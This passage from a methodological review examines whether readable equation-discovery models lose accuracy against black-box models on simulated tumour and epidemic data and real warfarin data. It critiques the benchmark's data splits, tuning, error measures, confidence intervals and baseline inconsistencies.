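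Saveliev and colleagues generate the validation and test data by running the simulator again with new seeds. The test patients come from the same equation and the same range of volumes and doses as the training patients, so the standard test does not show how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions. Holt and colleagues tested this by modifying the data so that the test volumes and treatments lay outside the training range. The Transformer's error rose from 0.026 to about 11,900, that of SINDy's equations from 0.30 to 5.9, and that of Holt and colleagues' own hybrid model from 0.009 to 0.085.

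### When the search can reach the true formula

Because ln(K/V) equals ln K − ln V, the tumour equation can be multiplied out into a plain sum:

dV/dt = (ρ ln K) V − ρ V ln V − δ V C − α V R − β V R²

The constant K is now part of a weight instead of being inside the logarithm. Each term is a simple expression in the inputs multiplied by one number, which is the form IGSR produces. The equation for the drug concentration also has this form.

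| Version | Terms in the true equations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | V, V ln V | 2 |
| Chemotherapy | the above, V C, C, drug dose | 5 |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | the above, V R, V R² | 7 |

IGSR keeps only six terms, which is enough for the third version because V R and V R² are interchangeable at the simulator's radiotherapy doses.

The choice of the Gompertz law helps methods that add up weighted terms, because other laws in pharmacology would not fit that form so neatly. For example, the body removes some drugs at a rate of aC/(b + C), known as Michaelis–Menten kinetics, and the standard version of IGSR cannot fit the inner constant b.

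A white-box model can have zero error when its search space includes the true formula. Neural networks and boosted trees can only approximate V ln V, so they keep some error however well they train. The white-box model is therefore more accurate whenever the search succeeds. The score mostly measures whether the search finds the formula, as IGSR did with 12 of 25 seeds on the third version, helped by a prompt that named the source paper.

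The simulator's one-day time step also makes an exact fit easier. The data contain one record per day, so the change between consecutive records is exactly what the formula gives. For instance, the drug equation removes half the concentration in each step. In a real body the concentration falls continuously, and at a constant rate of 0.5 per day it would fall by only 39% in a day, so daily differences would match the formula only approximately.

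*Data-Driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (Métayer, Ballesta and Martinelli, 2025) reviews methods for finding such equations. The methods first succeeded in physics and engineering, on systems that had few variables, all measured precisely, and followed well-established laws. Biological data are usually noisy and sparse, and many of the relevant quantities go unmeasured. The tumour data, however, resemble the physics problems in all these respects. This is common in the field. The review describes a standard collection of 63 test systems, only 12 of which have more than three variables.

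Simulated data let researchers check whether a formula is right as well as whether it predicts well, which no hospital dataset allows. Saveliev and colleagues could count how many of the correct terms each run found. But a hospital that wants to predict readmission has no reason to think that a short exact law exists, so a negative accuracy cost on the tumour data is little evidence of what the accuracy cost would be there.

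### Simulated epidemics

Covasim is an agent-based simulator, which means it follows each person in a population separately. Each person is susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious or recovered (which includes people who have died). Saveliev and colleagues simulated 24 populations of one million people for 60 days, starting each with between 10,000 and 100,000 infections. They repeated this for the validation and test data, and again for every seed.

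They mention various intervention policies, but the settings they report are Covasim's defaults, and they deliberately vary only the number of initial infections. The 24 populations are therefore runs of the same kind of epidemic from different starting points. A model that predicts them well may still fail for a country that closes its schools. Holt and colleagues tested a similar case by adding a lockdown absent from the training data. Their language model could adapt the hybrid model to the lockdown by changing a single parameter, whereas the purely data-driven methods would have needed new data.

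A short formula can approximate these epidemics, although none generated them. Textbook models count the people in each disease state and assume that new infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number of infectious people. With at least 10,000 infections, chance differences between individuals mostly cancel out, and the totals follow smooth curves. A formula for the totals still cannot be exact, because it leaves out how long each person has been infected and whom they have met.

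Neither a short formula nor a network can therefore reach an error of zero, so the COVID-19 data are a better test of the accuracy cost than the tumour data. They show whether a short formula can approximate a complicated process as well as a network can, but not how accurate either would be on real case counts, which arrive late and miss people who never took a test.

### Warfarin in 32 patients

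The data on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, accompany *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics* (Janssen, Bennis and Mathôt, 2022), a review of machine learning in drug modelling that uses them for demonstrations. Each of the 32 patients took one dose and then gave blood samples at up to 12 scheduled times between 15 minutes and five days later. This produced 251 concentration measurements, with a median of six per patient. The dataset also records weight, age and sex, and few of the patients were women.

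The warfarin concentration rises while the gut absorbs the drug and then falls as the body removes it. Standard equations describe this, but each person absorbs and removes the drug at a different rate, and nobody measured how much was still in the gut. Weight, age and sex explain only part of the variation. Unlike the tumour simulations, the warfarin data have noise, individual differences and few records. All three should favour simple models, because a flexible model can easily overfit about 176 training measurements.

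Janssen and colleagues trained a neural network on these data to predict warfarin concentration from age, sex, dose and time. Its curves looked reasonable within the period covered by the data, but beyond that period it predicted that the concentration would rise again. It also predicted warfarin in the blood when the dose was set to zero. A second network, built around the standard equations, correctly predicted none. A test set from the study would not have revealed the zero-dose error, because every patient took the drug.

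The warfarin test set is also very small, at about 38 measurements (15 per cent of 251), so one bad prediction can change the score a great deal. If a model is off by 0.5 mg/L on 37 of them and by 4 mg/L on the last, its mean squared error is 0.66. Without the last measurement, it would be 0.25.

### Whether the test patients are new

Saveliev and colleagues put 70% of the warfarin data into the training set and 15% each into the validation and test sets. They split the data "chronologically to maintain temporal causality", but they do not state whether they kept each patient's measurements together. Janssen and colleagues warn that researchers should keep them together, because otherwise the same person can appear in both the training and the test data. Their demonstration shows predictions for a "test set patient", which suggests that they held out whole patients. Saveliev and colleagues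 used Janssen and colleagues' pre-processing scripts, but a chronological split differs from a split by patient, and it's an odd choice for a study that measures time from each patient's dose.

If the data are split by hours since the dose, the training set contains the early samples and the test set contains the last samples from many of the same patients. The benchmark then measures forecasting beyond the training period, which favours equations. A formula for steady decline continues to predict decline, while boosted trees keep predicting the last value they learned and a neural network may behave as Janssen and colleagues observed.

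If the split follows the order of patients in the file, the test set contains about five people, most or all of them new to the model. A doctor with a new patient needs to know how well the model does on people it hasn't seen. But measurements from one person tend to be high or low together, so 38 measurements from five people carry less information than 38 from 38 different people.

Having the same patients in the training and test sets can also favour black boxes. In a group of 32, weight, age and sex together come close to identifying each person. A flexible model can memorise that a particular man of 82 kg has high concentrations and use this when he appears in the test set, which lowers its error there but doesn't help it predict for anyone else. A short formula can't store such facts, so the accuracy lost by using a transparent model would look larger than it is for new patients.

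Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation would avoid the problem. Researchers would train on 31 patients and test on the remaining one, once for each of the 32 patients, so all 251 measurements would serve as test data. This would also make the reported uncertainty more meaningful. In the simulated data, each seed generates new patients, so the spread of the results over 25 seeds includes differences between samples of patients. A chronological split is the same for every seed, so the spread on warfarin reflects only the random choices inside each method.

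### Forecasts and bedside predictions

In the tumour, epidemic and warfarin tasks, models predict a quantity that changes over time. Most bedside predictions are instead probabilities of one event, such as death from pneumonia, and models for actual lung cancer and COVID-19 patients usually estimate such probabilities too. Researchers can compare the squared errors of forecasts, but these tasks have no yes-or-no outcomes from which to calculate AUROC, calibration or net benefit.

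Doctors usually adjust the dose of warfarin according to the international normalized ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, rather than the drug's concentration in the blood. In *Application of machine learning techniques for warfarin dosage prediction*, Wani and Abeer predicted the INR from a large database of hospital records. A central difficulty in their study was that many values were missing, whereas the tumour and epidemic simulators record every value every day.

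## Fitting both sides and measuring the gap

The measured accuracy gap between a readable model and a black box depends on how much work researchers put into each, which score they calculate and how they allow for chance. An equation can beat a neural network only because researchers trained the network badly.

### Equal effort

Most methods have settings that training does not choose. For XGBoost they include the number of trees, their depth and the learning rate, which is the fraction of each new tree's correction that the model adds. Researchers tune these settings by trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best validation score. In a fair comparison, both sides use the same training patients and input variables, and researchers try a similar number of combinations for each.

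On hospital records, for example, a researcher could try 50 random combinations of settings for XGBoost and 50 for an additive model, then use cross-validation on the training data to choose one combination for each. The researcher would then refit both models on all the training data and calculate each model's test score once.

Saveliev and colleagues used XGBoost's default settings for every dataset, from about 176 warfarin measurements to about 60,000 daily records of simulated tumours. A hundred trees with six levels can memorise the warfarin data, so fewer or shallower trees might predict better. On the tumour data, more trees would divide the curve into finer steps. XGBoost's reported errors are therefore probably higher than those of well-tuned boosted trees.

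They examined their own method more closely, testing how its results change with the number of terms proposed per round, the search depth and the prompt wording. Over ten seeds on tumours with both treatments, the detailed default prompt gave a normalised error of 0.00127 and a shorter prompt gave 0.0219, although the interval for the shorter prompt was wide.

Search budgets are hard to equalise because methods search in different ways. Saveliev and colleagues limited methods to 30 iterations where that setting applied. GPLearn scores about 30,000 formulas in 30 generations, while IGSR evaluates at most about 150 equations but calls a language model to write the terms. A limit on computing time would favour GPLearn, which took about 92 seconds per run compared with 383 for IGSR.

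They also ran the language-model methods with the same budget of about 265,000 tokens, the pieces of text these models read and write. On tumours with both treatments, LLM-SR's error fell from 32.1 to 9.88 with about four times as many tokens. LaSR's error rose from 3.97 to 101 when its budget fell from 5.2 million tokens to about 273,000. IGSR kept a large lead, with an error of 0.016 against 2.66 for the runner-up, ICSR. This is good evidence that IGSR uses a language model efficiently, but the experiment covered one dataset, used five seeds and included no black-box models.

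The number of seeds also differed. Saveliev and colleagues ran the language-model methods with 25 seeds. For the other methods, they state that they reused 10-seed averages from *Data-Driven Discovery of Dynamical Systems in Pharmacology using Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Holt, Qian and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers. But the figures do not match. On untreated tumours, SINDy's error is 325 in the earlier paper and 335 in the later one, and the Transformer's is 7.07 and 0.0375. The later table's caption also lists 25 seeds for all the results. A reader cannot tell which runs produced the black-box figures, or whether those runs used the same simulated patients as the equations.

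Clear reporting would prevent this confusion. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should describe every step of model building, including tuning, and report confidence intervals for performance.

### One recurrent network, very different scores

The recurrent network's results show how much a baseline can vary. Two 2024 papers and the 2026 benchmark report its mean squared error on datasets with the same names. The hybrid paper in the table is the one by Holt and colleagues that automated the design of hybrid models.

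| Data | Hybrid paper, 2024 | Pharmacology paper, 2024 | IGSR paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, untreated | 1,170,000 | 1,160,000 | 0.00133 |
| Tumours, chemotherapy | 708 | 719 | 0.00685 |
| Tumours, both treatments | 136 | 137 | 0.013 |
| COVID-19 | 13,800 | 13,900 | 0.000000059 |
| Warfarin | not included | 0.0495 | 0.756 |

On untreated tumours, the error in 2024 was almost 900 million times the error in 2026. The simulator is unlikely to explain this, because the largest tumour in the 2024 data was 4,852 cm³, which is what the growth constants that IGSR recovered predict for the largest starting tumour after 59 days.

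The simulator's equation also allows a rough calculation of how badly some trivial rules would do. A prediction of tomorrow's volume has the same error as a prediction of the daily change, because the two differ only by today's volume, which is known.

| Rule for untreated tumours | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Tomorrow's volume is the average volume in the data, about 1,800 cm³ | about 1.2 million |
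| Tomorrow's volume is the same as today's | about 2,650 |
| Every tumour grows by the average amount, about 48 cm³ a day | about 330 |

The 2024 network did about as well as the first rule, which ignores the patient. Using today's volume as the prediction would have been more than 400 times as accurate. Including such a rule in the comparison would have shown that the network had not learned the task.

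The published descriptions suggest three possible causes, one of which is the prediction target. Holt and colleagues trained the network to predict the next day's volume directly. Tumours grow by only about 3% a day on average, so the network first has to learn to copy today's volume precisely. The 2026 benchmark task was to predict the rate of change. An error of 0.00133 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.036 cm³ a day, and to achieve that, a network that produced whole volumes would have to be accurate to about one part in 50,000. The 2026 network therefore probably predicted the change.

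Another possible cause is the scale of the target. Holt and colleagues normalised the inputs, which usually means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation, but they do not mention normalising the target. If it stayed in cubic centimetres, the last layer had to turn hidden-state values between −1 and 1 into volumes in the thousands. Treated tumours are smaller, which fits with the lower errors on the treated datasets.

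Scaling also affects the COVID-19 figures. The hybrid paper describes the variables as shares of the population between 0 and 1, and the squared error of any sensible prediction of a share is below 1. Most methods in that paper have errors between 1 and 100 on these data, so the researchers must have computed the errors in other units. The 2024 and 2026 errors on COVID-19 are not comparable.

The third possible cause is the learning rate. Holt and colleagues gave the recurrent network the rate they used for their own hybrid method, 0.01, to make it competitive, but this is not the same as tuning the network. A rate that suits an equation with a dozen constants can be far too high for a network with about half a million weights. They trained the Transformer with a rate of 0.00005, and its error on untreated tumours was 7.48. Researchers could separate the three causes by rerunning the network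 and changing the target, the scaling and the learning rate one at a time.

SINDy has a similar problem. Its error of about 330 in all three papers matches the error from predicting average growth for every tumour. In the hybrid paper, SINDy deletes every term whose weight is below 0.02. The best straight line through the growth data has a weight of about 0.015 on volume, so SINDy would delete the volume term and keep only a constant. Without that deletion, the straight line would have an error of about 34. A lower threshold might therefore have produced some of the improvement that Saveliev and colleagues obtained by adding logarithms to SINDy's library.

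The choice of baseline can change the sign of the accuracy cost. On warfarin, the best equation in the 2026 benchmark has an error of 0.497 and the best black box has 0.593, so the cost is −0.096. If the recurrent network had an error of 0.0495, as it did in the pharmacology paper, the cost would be +0.45. The two studies may have split or scaled the data differently, and the earlier one describes 33 patients instead of 32, so their figures shouldn't be mixed. But readers who saw only one of the papers would draw opposite conclusions depending on which one they read. The pharmacology paper's caption adds to the confusion by describing the researchers' method, D3, as consistently having the lowest error, although the recurrent network's error is clearly lower on warfarin.

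### Squared error and its units

For n predictions, the mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (predicted − true)²

Squaring makes large misses count heavily, since one miss of 10 adds as much as a hundred misses of 1. The result is in squared units, such as (cm³ per day)² for tumour growth. Taking the square root gives the typical size of a miss in the original units, which a clinician can judge more easily.

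When a model predicts several quantities, Saveliev and colleagues average their errors. In one example with both treatments, the error was 0.0109 for tumour growth and practically zero for the drug concentration, so the overall error was 0.0055. Adding an easy second target halved the reported error without improving the tumour prediction. The average also mixes squared cubic centimetres with squared milligrams per cubic metre, so its value depends on the choice of units.

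Because of the units, nobody can compare an MSE on tumours with one on genomic data. The difference and the ratio of two errors can also rank datasets in opposite orders:

| | Untreated tumours | Genomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Best equation | 0.000056 | 0.0111 |
| Best black box | 0.00133 | 0.00724 |
| Difference (equation − black box) | −0.0013 | +0.0039 |
| Ratio (equation ÷ black box) | 0.04 | 1.5 |
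| Error ÷ variance, equation | 0.0000002 | about 0.82 |
| Error ÷ variance, black box | 0.000004 | about 0.54 |

The genomic gap is three times as large as the tumour gap when measured as a difference, but the tumour gap is much larger when measured as a ratio, because the black box has 24 times the error of the equation. Neither the black box's miss of 0.036 cm³ a day nor the equation's miss of 0.0075 is of clinical interest when the average tumour grows by 48 cm³. Ratios become very large when one error is close to zero, which happens easily on simulated data without noise.

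Dividing the MSE by the variance of the true values gives the normalised error, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the average and 0 for a perfect model, whatever the units. On the tumour data, both models explain more than 99.999% of the variation. On the genomic data, the equation explains about 18% and the black box about 46%. These percentages are approximate because the variance is inferred from the normalised error of 0.824 that Saveliev and colleagues report for their equations in a separate ten-seed experiment. The normalised difference between the models is about 0.29 on the genomic data and practically zero on the tumour data. This is a much better guide than the raw MSE difference to what a user would lose by choosing the equation.

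Even a normalised error is hard to interpret if the target is unclear. Saveliev and colleagues describe the warfarin task in one place as predicting how fast patients clear the drug and in another as a set of concentration measurements. These quantities have different units, and a doctor would need to know which one the model predicts before deciding whether its error is acceptable.

### Scores for predictions of risk

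Most clinical models predict the risk of a yes-or-no event, so they need other measures. The AUROC compares every patient who had the event with every patient who did not:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and puts the 12% patient below the 20% patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

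Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the patients would stay in the same order. The AUROC therefore cannot show whether a predicted risk of 10% means that about 10 in 100 such patients have the event. It also gives every pair the same weight, including pairs of patients whom no doctor would treat differently. An improvement of 0.01 means the model ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly, which may not change any decision.

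To check calibration, researchers often fit a small logistic regression to the test patients:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and a equal to 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% actually have a risk of 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a risk of 25%. To find the calibration intercept, researchers fix b at 1 and fit only a, which should be 0. An intercept of −0.69 means the true odds are half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of about 11%.

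Researchers can often repair poor calibration easily by estimating a and b on validation data and using them to correct the predictions for new patients. A fair comparison applies this correction to both models or to neither. Otherwise the gap may reflect a correction that one model lacks.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted risks, with the outcome coded as 1 for an event and 0 for no event:

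Brier = (1/n) Σ (predicted risk − outcome)²

The Brier score improves with better ranking and better calibration, but its size also depends on how common the event is. A model that gives everyone the average risk p has a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.097 for the pneumonia patients, whose death rate was 10.86%. A score of 0.090 would be only 7% better than that baseline, although it might look excellent on a scale from 0 to 1.

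None of these measures takes into account what happens to patients as a result of the prediction. Net benefit does this by choosing a threshold, the risk above which the doctor would act:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients with the event whom the model flags (true positives), FP is the number without the event whom it flags (false positives), n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) comes from the doctor's choice of threshold. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for every necessary one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive.

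For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the event and the threshold is 10%. A points score and a neural network each produce 200 false positives, but the points score finds 80 of the patients with the event and the network finds 84.

Points score: 80/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.058

Neural network: 84/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.062

The accuracy cost of the points score is 0.004, or four more missed patients per 1,000. If the network produced 236 false positives instead of 200, its net benefit would fall to 0.058, the same as the points score's, because the 36 extra false positives would cancel out the four extra patients found. Both models are useful here, since treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 and so does treating everybody (100/1,000 − (900/1,000) × (1/9) = 0).

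Doctors disagree about thresholds, so researchers usually calculate net benefit for a range of them and plot the results as a decision curve. A black box may be better at a threshold of 10% and no better at 30%, so a hospital can compare the models at the thresholds it would use.

In a 2025 review of 32 performance measures for medical prediction models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. They advise against relying on the F1 score and on accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly. A model that predicts survival for every pneumonia patient would be useless despite an accuracy of 89%.

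A single measure can understate or overstate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model. Rounding the weights of a points score may barely change how it ranks patients but distort their predicted risks, so the loss would be small in AUROC and larger in calibration. A neural network can have better AUROC but worse calibration than an interpretable model. In either case, net benefit at the hospital's threshold is the measure closest to what patients would notice.

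### How certain the gap is

Two models tested on the same patients share much of the chance variation in their scores, because some patients are hard to predict for both. Researchers should therefore calculate the difference in performance for each patient or dataset and then put a confidence interval around the average difference.

Suppose an equation has errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on five simulated datasets, and a network has errors of 9, 18, 29, 38 and 49 on the same datasets. Taken separately, the averages are 30 and 28.6, each with an interval of about ±20, so the models look indistinguishable. The paired differences are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.4 with an interval from 0.7 to 2.1, so the network is clearly better.

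Pairing also matters in the example of the 1,000 patients, where the network found four more patients with the event. Suppose the two models raise the same 200 false alarms. If the network finds ten patients whom the points score misses, and misses six whom the score finds, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −4 to +12 patients. If the network finds the same 80 patients as the score plus four more, the interval is roughly 0 to 8. The 1,000 patients don't settle the question in either case, but the uncertainty differs, and a paper that reports only the totals of 80 and 84 leaves out what a reader needs to work it out.

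Saveliev and colleagues give an interval for each method separately, calculated from its test errors over the seeds:

average ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of seeds and t is a constant that depends on n (2.06 for 25 seeds and 2.26 for 10). For the same s, an interval from 10 seeds is about 1.7 times as wide as one from 25.

The formula works poorly when a few runs fail badly. IGSR's interval on untreated tumours runs from about −0.00001 to 0.00012, although a squared error cannot be negative. LLM-SR's error on tumours with both treatments is 32.1 ± 48.4, an interval that also includes negative values. Medians, or the average logarithm of the ratio between the two errors, would describe such results better. Saveliev and colleagues use medians for a separate collection of 128 equation-finding problems, noting that outliers affect the average.

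The warfarin intervals do not account for differences between groups of patients. XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so it should give the same warfarin error every time on a fixed split. But Saveliev and colleagues report 1.67 ± 0.473, so something other than XGBoost, perhaps the split, must have varied between seeds.

Reshuffling the split would not show a doctor how the gap might change with a different group of patients, because every version would still contain the same 32 people. If one of them clears warfarin unusually slowly and the equation happens to predict that person well, all 25 seeds will repeat the lucky result and the interval will be narrow. Running 1,000 seeds would make it narrower still without adding any patients.

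The bootstrap gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty in the gap. The researcher makes both models' predictions by leave-one-patient-out cross-validation, then draws 32 patients with replacement from the original 32, keeping each patient's measurements together. The researcher calculates the difference between the two models' errors on this sample and repeats the draw perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval, which is likely to be wide, as it should be with 32 patients. The interval still leaves out some of the uncertainty from training, which the researcher could include by refitting both models for every draw.

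### Choosing the winner by its test score

Choosing the best white-box model and the best black-box model by test score favours models that scored well on the test patients by chance.

Suppose all the models in a study are equally good and their test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best score among four models overstates that model's true performance by about 1.03σ, and the best among eleven by about 1.59σ. Comparing the best test score from each side of the IGSR benchmark therefore favors the eleven white-box methods over the four black boxes by about 0.56σ, simply because there are more of them. The real advantage is smaller, because models tested on the same patients have partly correlated chance errors, but it is largest on small test sets such as warfarin, where σ is large.

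In the pharmacology paper by Holt and colleagues, the best results are far from typical. Their warfarin case study reports a test error of 0.39 for D3's best equation and 0.271 for its best hybrid model, against 0.646 for a standard equation from the literature, and they conclude that D3 outperforms existing models. But over ten seeds, the average error was 19.6 ± 40.3 for D3's equations and 0.647 ± 0.167 for its hybrids. On average, the hybrids were therefore no better than the standard equation, and D3's equations were far worse because some runs failed badly. The case study also omits the recurrent network, whose average error of 0.0495 in the same paper is lower than D3's best result.

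Researchers can reasonably run a search ten times and keep the best model if they choose it on validation data, because the choice then doesn't influence the test error they report. To compare the two sides, they likewise pick one white-box model and one black box by validation score, and only then calculate the paired difference on the test patients. If the dataset is too small for a separate validation set, they can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole process, including the tuning and the choice of winner, inside each training fold. Each patient's test prediction then comes from a model that was trained and chosen without that patient.

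## Results on lung cancer, COVID-19 and warfarin data

In the 2026 benchmark by Saveliev and colleagues, the best equation was clearly more accurate than every black box on three of these five datasets, and the confidence intervals overlap on the other two. The table gives the test errors with 95% intervals. It also lists the second-best equation method, because most of the good results come from one method, IGSR.

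| Data | Best equation | Best black box | Equation ÷ black box | Second-best equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, untreated | IGSR, 0.0000564 ± 0.0000679 | recurrent network, 0.00133 ± 0.00049 | 0.04 | ICL, 0.0557 |
| Tumours, chemotherapy | IGSR, 0.0013 ± 0.0010 | recurrent network, 0.00685 ± 0.0022 | 0.19 | PySR, 0.12 |
| Tumours, both treatments | IGSR, 0.0141 ± 0.0087 | recurrent network, 0.0130 ± 0.0055 | 1.08 | PySR, 0.399 |
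| COVID-19 (errors × 10⁻⁸) | IGSR, 5.01 ± 0.18 | recurrent network, 5.88 ± 0.15 | 0.85 | ICL, 9.35 |
| Warfarin | ICSR, 0.497 ± 0.065 | DyNODE, 0.593 ± 0.077 | 0.84 | IGSR, 0.565 ± 0.113 |

### Simulated tumours

On untreated tumours, the recurrent network's error is about 24 times IGSR's, but this ratio is a poor guide to how useful either model would be. IGSR-Agent, the variant with a second language model, has an error of 0.0000025. That raises the ratio to about 540, although the difference between IGSR and IGSR-Agent is too small to matter for planning treatment.

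The benchmark scores one day's change at a time, but a doctor would want to know the tumour's volume weeks later. Ziaei Bideh and Gryak run their finished equations from the starting point and compare the whole path with the data. Doing the same here would change little. If the network missed by its typical 0.036 cm³ in the same direction every day for 60 days, its forecast would be off by a few cubic centimetres, for tumours that can exceed 4,800 cm³.

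With chemotherapy, the network's error is about five times the equation's, but both are again tiny. Even if all of the error came from tumour growth rather than drug concentration, the equation would typically be off by about 0.05 cm³ a day and the network by 0.12. By comparison, a drug concentration of 5 mg/m³ removes about 14 cm³ a day from a tumour of 100 cm³. The two results are good evidence that IGSR can find a known law in clean data, but not that a patient would be better off with the equation.

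With both treatments, the average error of IGSR's equations is 8% higher than the network's, and the intervals overlap almost completely. In 12 of its 25 runs, IGSR found the growth law and was far more accurate than the network. The other 13 runs only approximated the law and had nearly twice the network's error, which accounts for most of IGSR's average.

A researcher could run IGSR several times and keep the best run. If each run has a 48% chance of finding the law, the chance that at least one of five finds it is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%, and the researcher could clearly identify that run by its validation error. Five runs would take about half an hour. The tie is based on an average run, so it understates how well IGSR can do on this dataset.

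The dataset contains only relevant variables, which makes the search easier. Saveliev and colleagues added columns of random numbers to see how much this mattered. IGSR's error rose from 0.0141 to 0.084 with five extra columns, to 2.99 with 75 and to 4.88 with 150. The intervals for the last two figures are wider than the averages, so a few bad runs probably account for much of the rise. The researchers ran this test only on language-model methods, and IGSR remained by far the best of them, but the network's error might have risen more or less than IGSR's. Hospital records often contain dozens of columns unrelated to the outcome, so the results on clean data overstate how well the equations would perform on such records, by an unknown amount.

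### Simulated epidemics and real warfarin patients

On COVID-19, IGSR's error is 15% lower than the recurrent network's, and the intervals do not overlap. The size of the errors suggests that the variables are shares of the population. If so, IGSR's typical miss in a population of one million is about 224 people a day, and the network's is about 242.

There may be little room to improve on either figure. In Covasim, who infects whom is random, so the count on a day with 40,000 expected infections would vary by about 200 (the square root of 40,000) through chance alone. Even SINDy, which is limited to polynomials, would typically miss by only about 380 people. Its library includes the product of the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, the main term in textbook epidemic models. The accuracy cost on these data is therefore close to zero, and slightly negative.

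Warfarin is the only dataset here with real patients, but it provides the weakest evidence. ICSR's error is 0.096 below that of DyNODE, the best black box. A rough calculation from their two intervals puts the difference between 0 and 0.19. That range doesn't account for two problems described earlier. The researchers compared the best of eleven equations with the best of four black boxes, and every run used the same 32 people. IGSR's error is only 0.028 below DyNODE's, which is well within the noise.

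The warfarin result is evidence against the strong claim that a readable model must lose a lot of accuracy on real drug data. Three of the four black boxes did much worse than both ICSR and IGSR. XGBoost with its default settings had an error of 1.67, more than three times ICSR's. But a better-tuned black box or a different set of patients could easily close a gap of 0.096.

### How the other equation methods did

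Comparing only the best method on each side hides how badly most of the equation methods performed. Without IGSR, the best equation would have had 42 times the network's error on untreated tumours, 18 times with chemotherapy, 31 times with both treatments and 1.6 times on COVID-19. The accuracy cost would have been positive on all four simulated datasets.

The median method gives a rough idea of what a researcher would get by picking a method without knowing which is best:

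| Data | Median of 11 equation methods | Median of 4 black boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours, untreated | 33.4 | 0.025 |
| Tumours, chemotherapy | 21.2 | 0.17 |
| Tumours, both treatments | 32.1 | 0.34 |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Warfarin | 1.15 | 0.78 |

By this measure the black boxes do best on every dataset, though some of the equation methods were never serious candidates. ZeroShot, which uses constants guessed by the language model, had an error of about 21 trillion on untreated tumours. Refitting the constants of the same equation by least squares reduced this to 0.142, so the language model's formula was good but its constants were very inaccurate.

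Other failures look like problems with how the researchers ran the methods. PySR had an error of 669 on untreated tumours but only 0.12 on tumours with chemotherapy, although the untreated problem is easier. A working search should at least have found the average growth, a constant that alone would have halved the error. LaSR, also a genetic search, had almost the same errors as PySR on untreated tumours (658) and on warfarin (30.1, against PySR's 29.9), so the two methods probably share a fault, perhaps in the settings or in how the program read the data.

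LLM-SR's error on untreated tumours was 33.4, close to the roughly 34 that a straight line through the growth data would give. The interval around that error has a width of exactly zero. The benchmark simulates new patients for every seed, so even an identical equation should score slightly differently each time, and the paper does not explain why the error did not vary.

DyNODE, the best black box on warfarin, performed poorly on the three tumour datasets, with errors of 497, 355 and 398. On the dataset with both treatments, this is worse than deleting the chemotherapy term from a correct equation, which would add about 320 to the error averaged over both outputs. In 2024, Holt and colleagues reported an error of 0.0115 for DyNODE on a variation of the same tumour data, so the network's design does not explain the large errors.

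### What a neural network added to the equations in 2024

The same research group had found the opposite two years earlier. In a separate experiment for their 2024 paper on hybrid models, Holt and colleagues restricted the language model to equations. The table compares the results with those of the hybrids and the Transformer, which was the best black box on all four datasets.

| Data | Equation only | Equation + network | Transformer |
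|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, untreated | 59.4 | 4.41 ± 8.07 | 7.48 ± 1.06 |
| Tumours, chemotherapy | 4.8 | 0.0889 ± 0.0453 | 0.348 ± 0.062 |
| Tumours, both treatments | 2.42 | 0.131 ± 0.198 | 0.216 ± 0.035 |
| COVID-19 | 5.92 | 1.72 ± 2.28 | 0.309 ± 0.222 |

Adding the network reduced the error by a factor of 13 on untreated tumours, 54 on those treated with chemotherapy, 18 on those given both treatments and 3.4 on COVID-19. The accuracy cost compares the equation with the Transformer, because a hybrid is not a white-box model. It was positive on every dataset, and the equation's error was 8 to 19 times the Transformer's.

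An exact formula exists for the tumour data, so a good enough search would have made the network unnecessary. The equation alone had an error of 59.4 on untreated tumours, worse than a straight line, so the network was compensating for a failed search or a failed fit of the constants. The network helped least on COVID-19, where no short formula is exact and even a perfect search would have left errors to correct. By 2026 IGSR could find the tumour law in many of its runs, and the sign of the accuracy cost changed on untreated tumours, tumours treated with chemotherapy and COVID-19. The simulators had not changed, so each paper's results reflect the state of equation search at the time more than anything about tumours.

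In the 2024 results, the hybrid method has a clear lead only on tumours treated with chemotherapy alone. Its lead on untreated tumours and on tumours given both treatments could be chance. On COVID-19, the Transformer's error is less than a fifth of the hybrid's, despite the caption's claim that the hybrid "achieves the lowest test prediction error". The intervals overlap, however, so the Transformer's lead could also be chance.

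Holt and colleagues also tested DyNODE outside the training range, where equations are supposed to have an advantage. DyNODE's error rose from 0.0115 inside the range to 1.75 outside it, but was lower than that of SINDy's equations in both cases. Equations extrapolate well when they have the right form, which SINDy's polynomials did not.

### Equations for patients who differ

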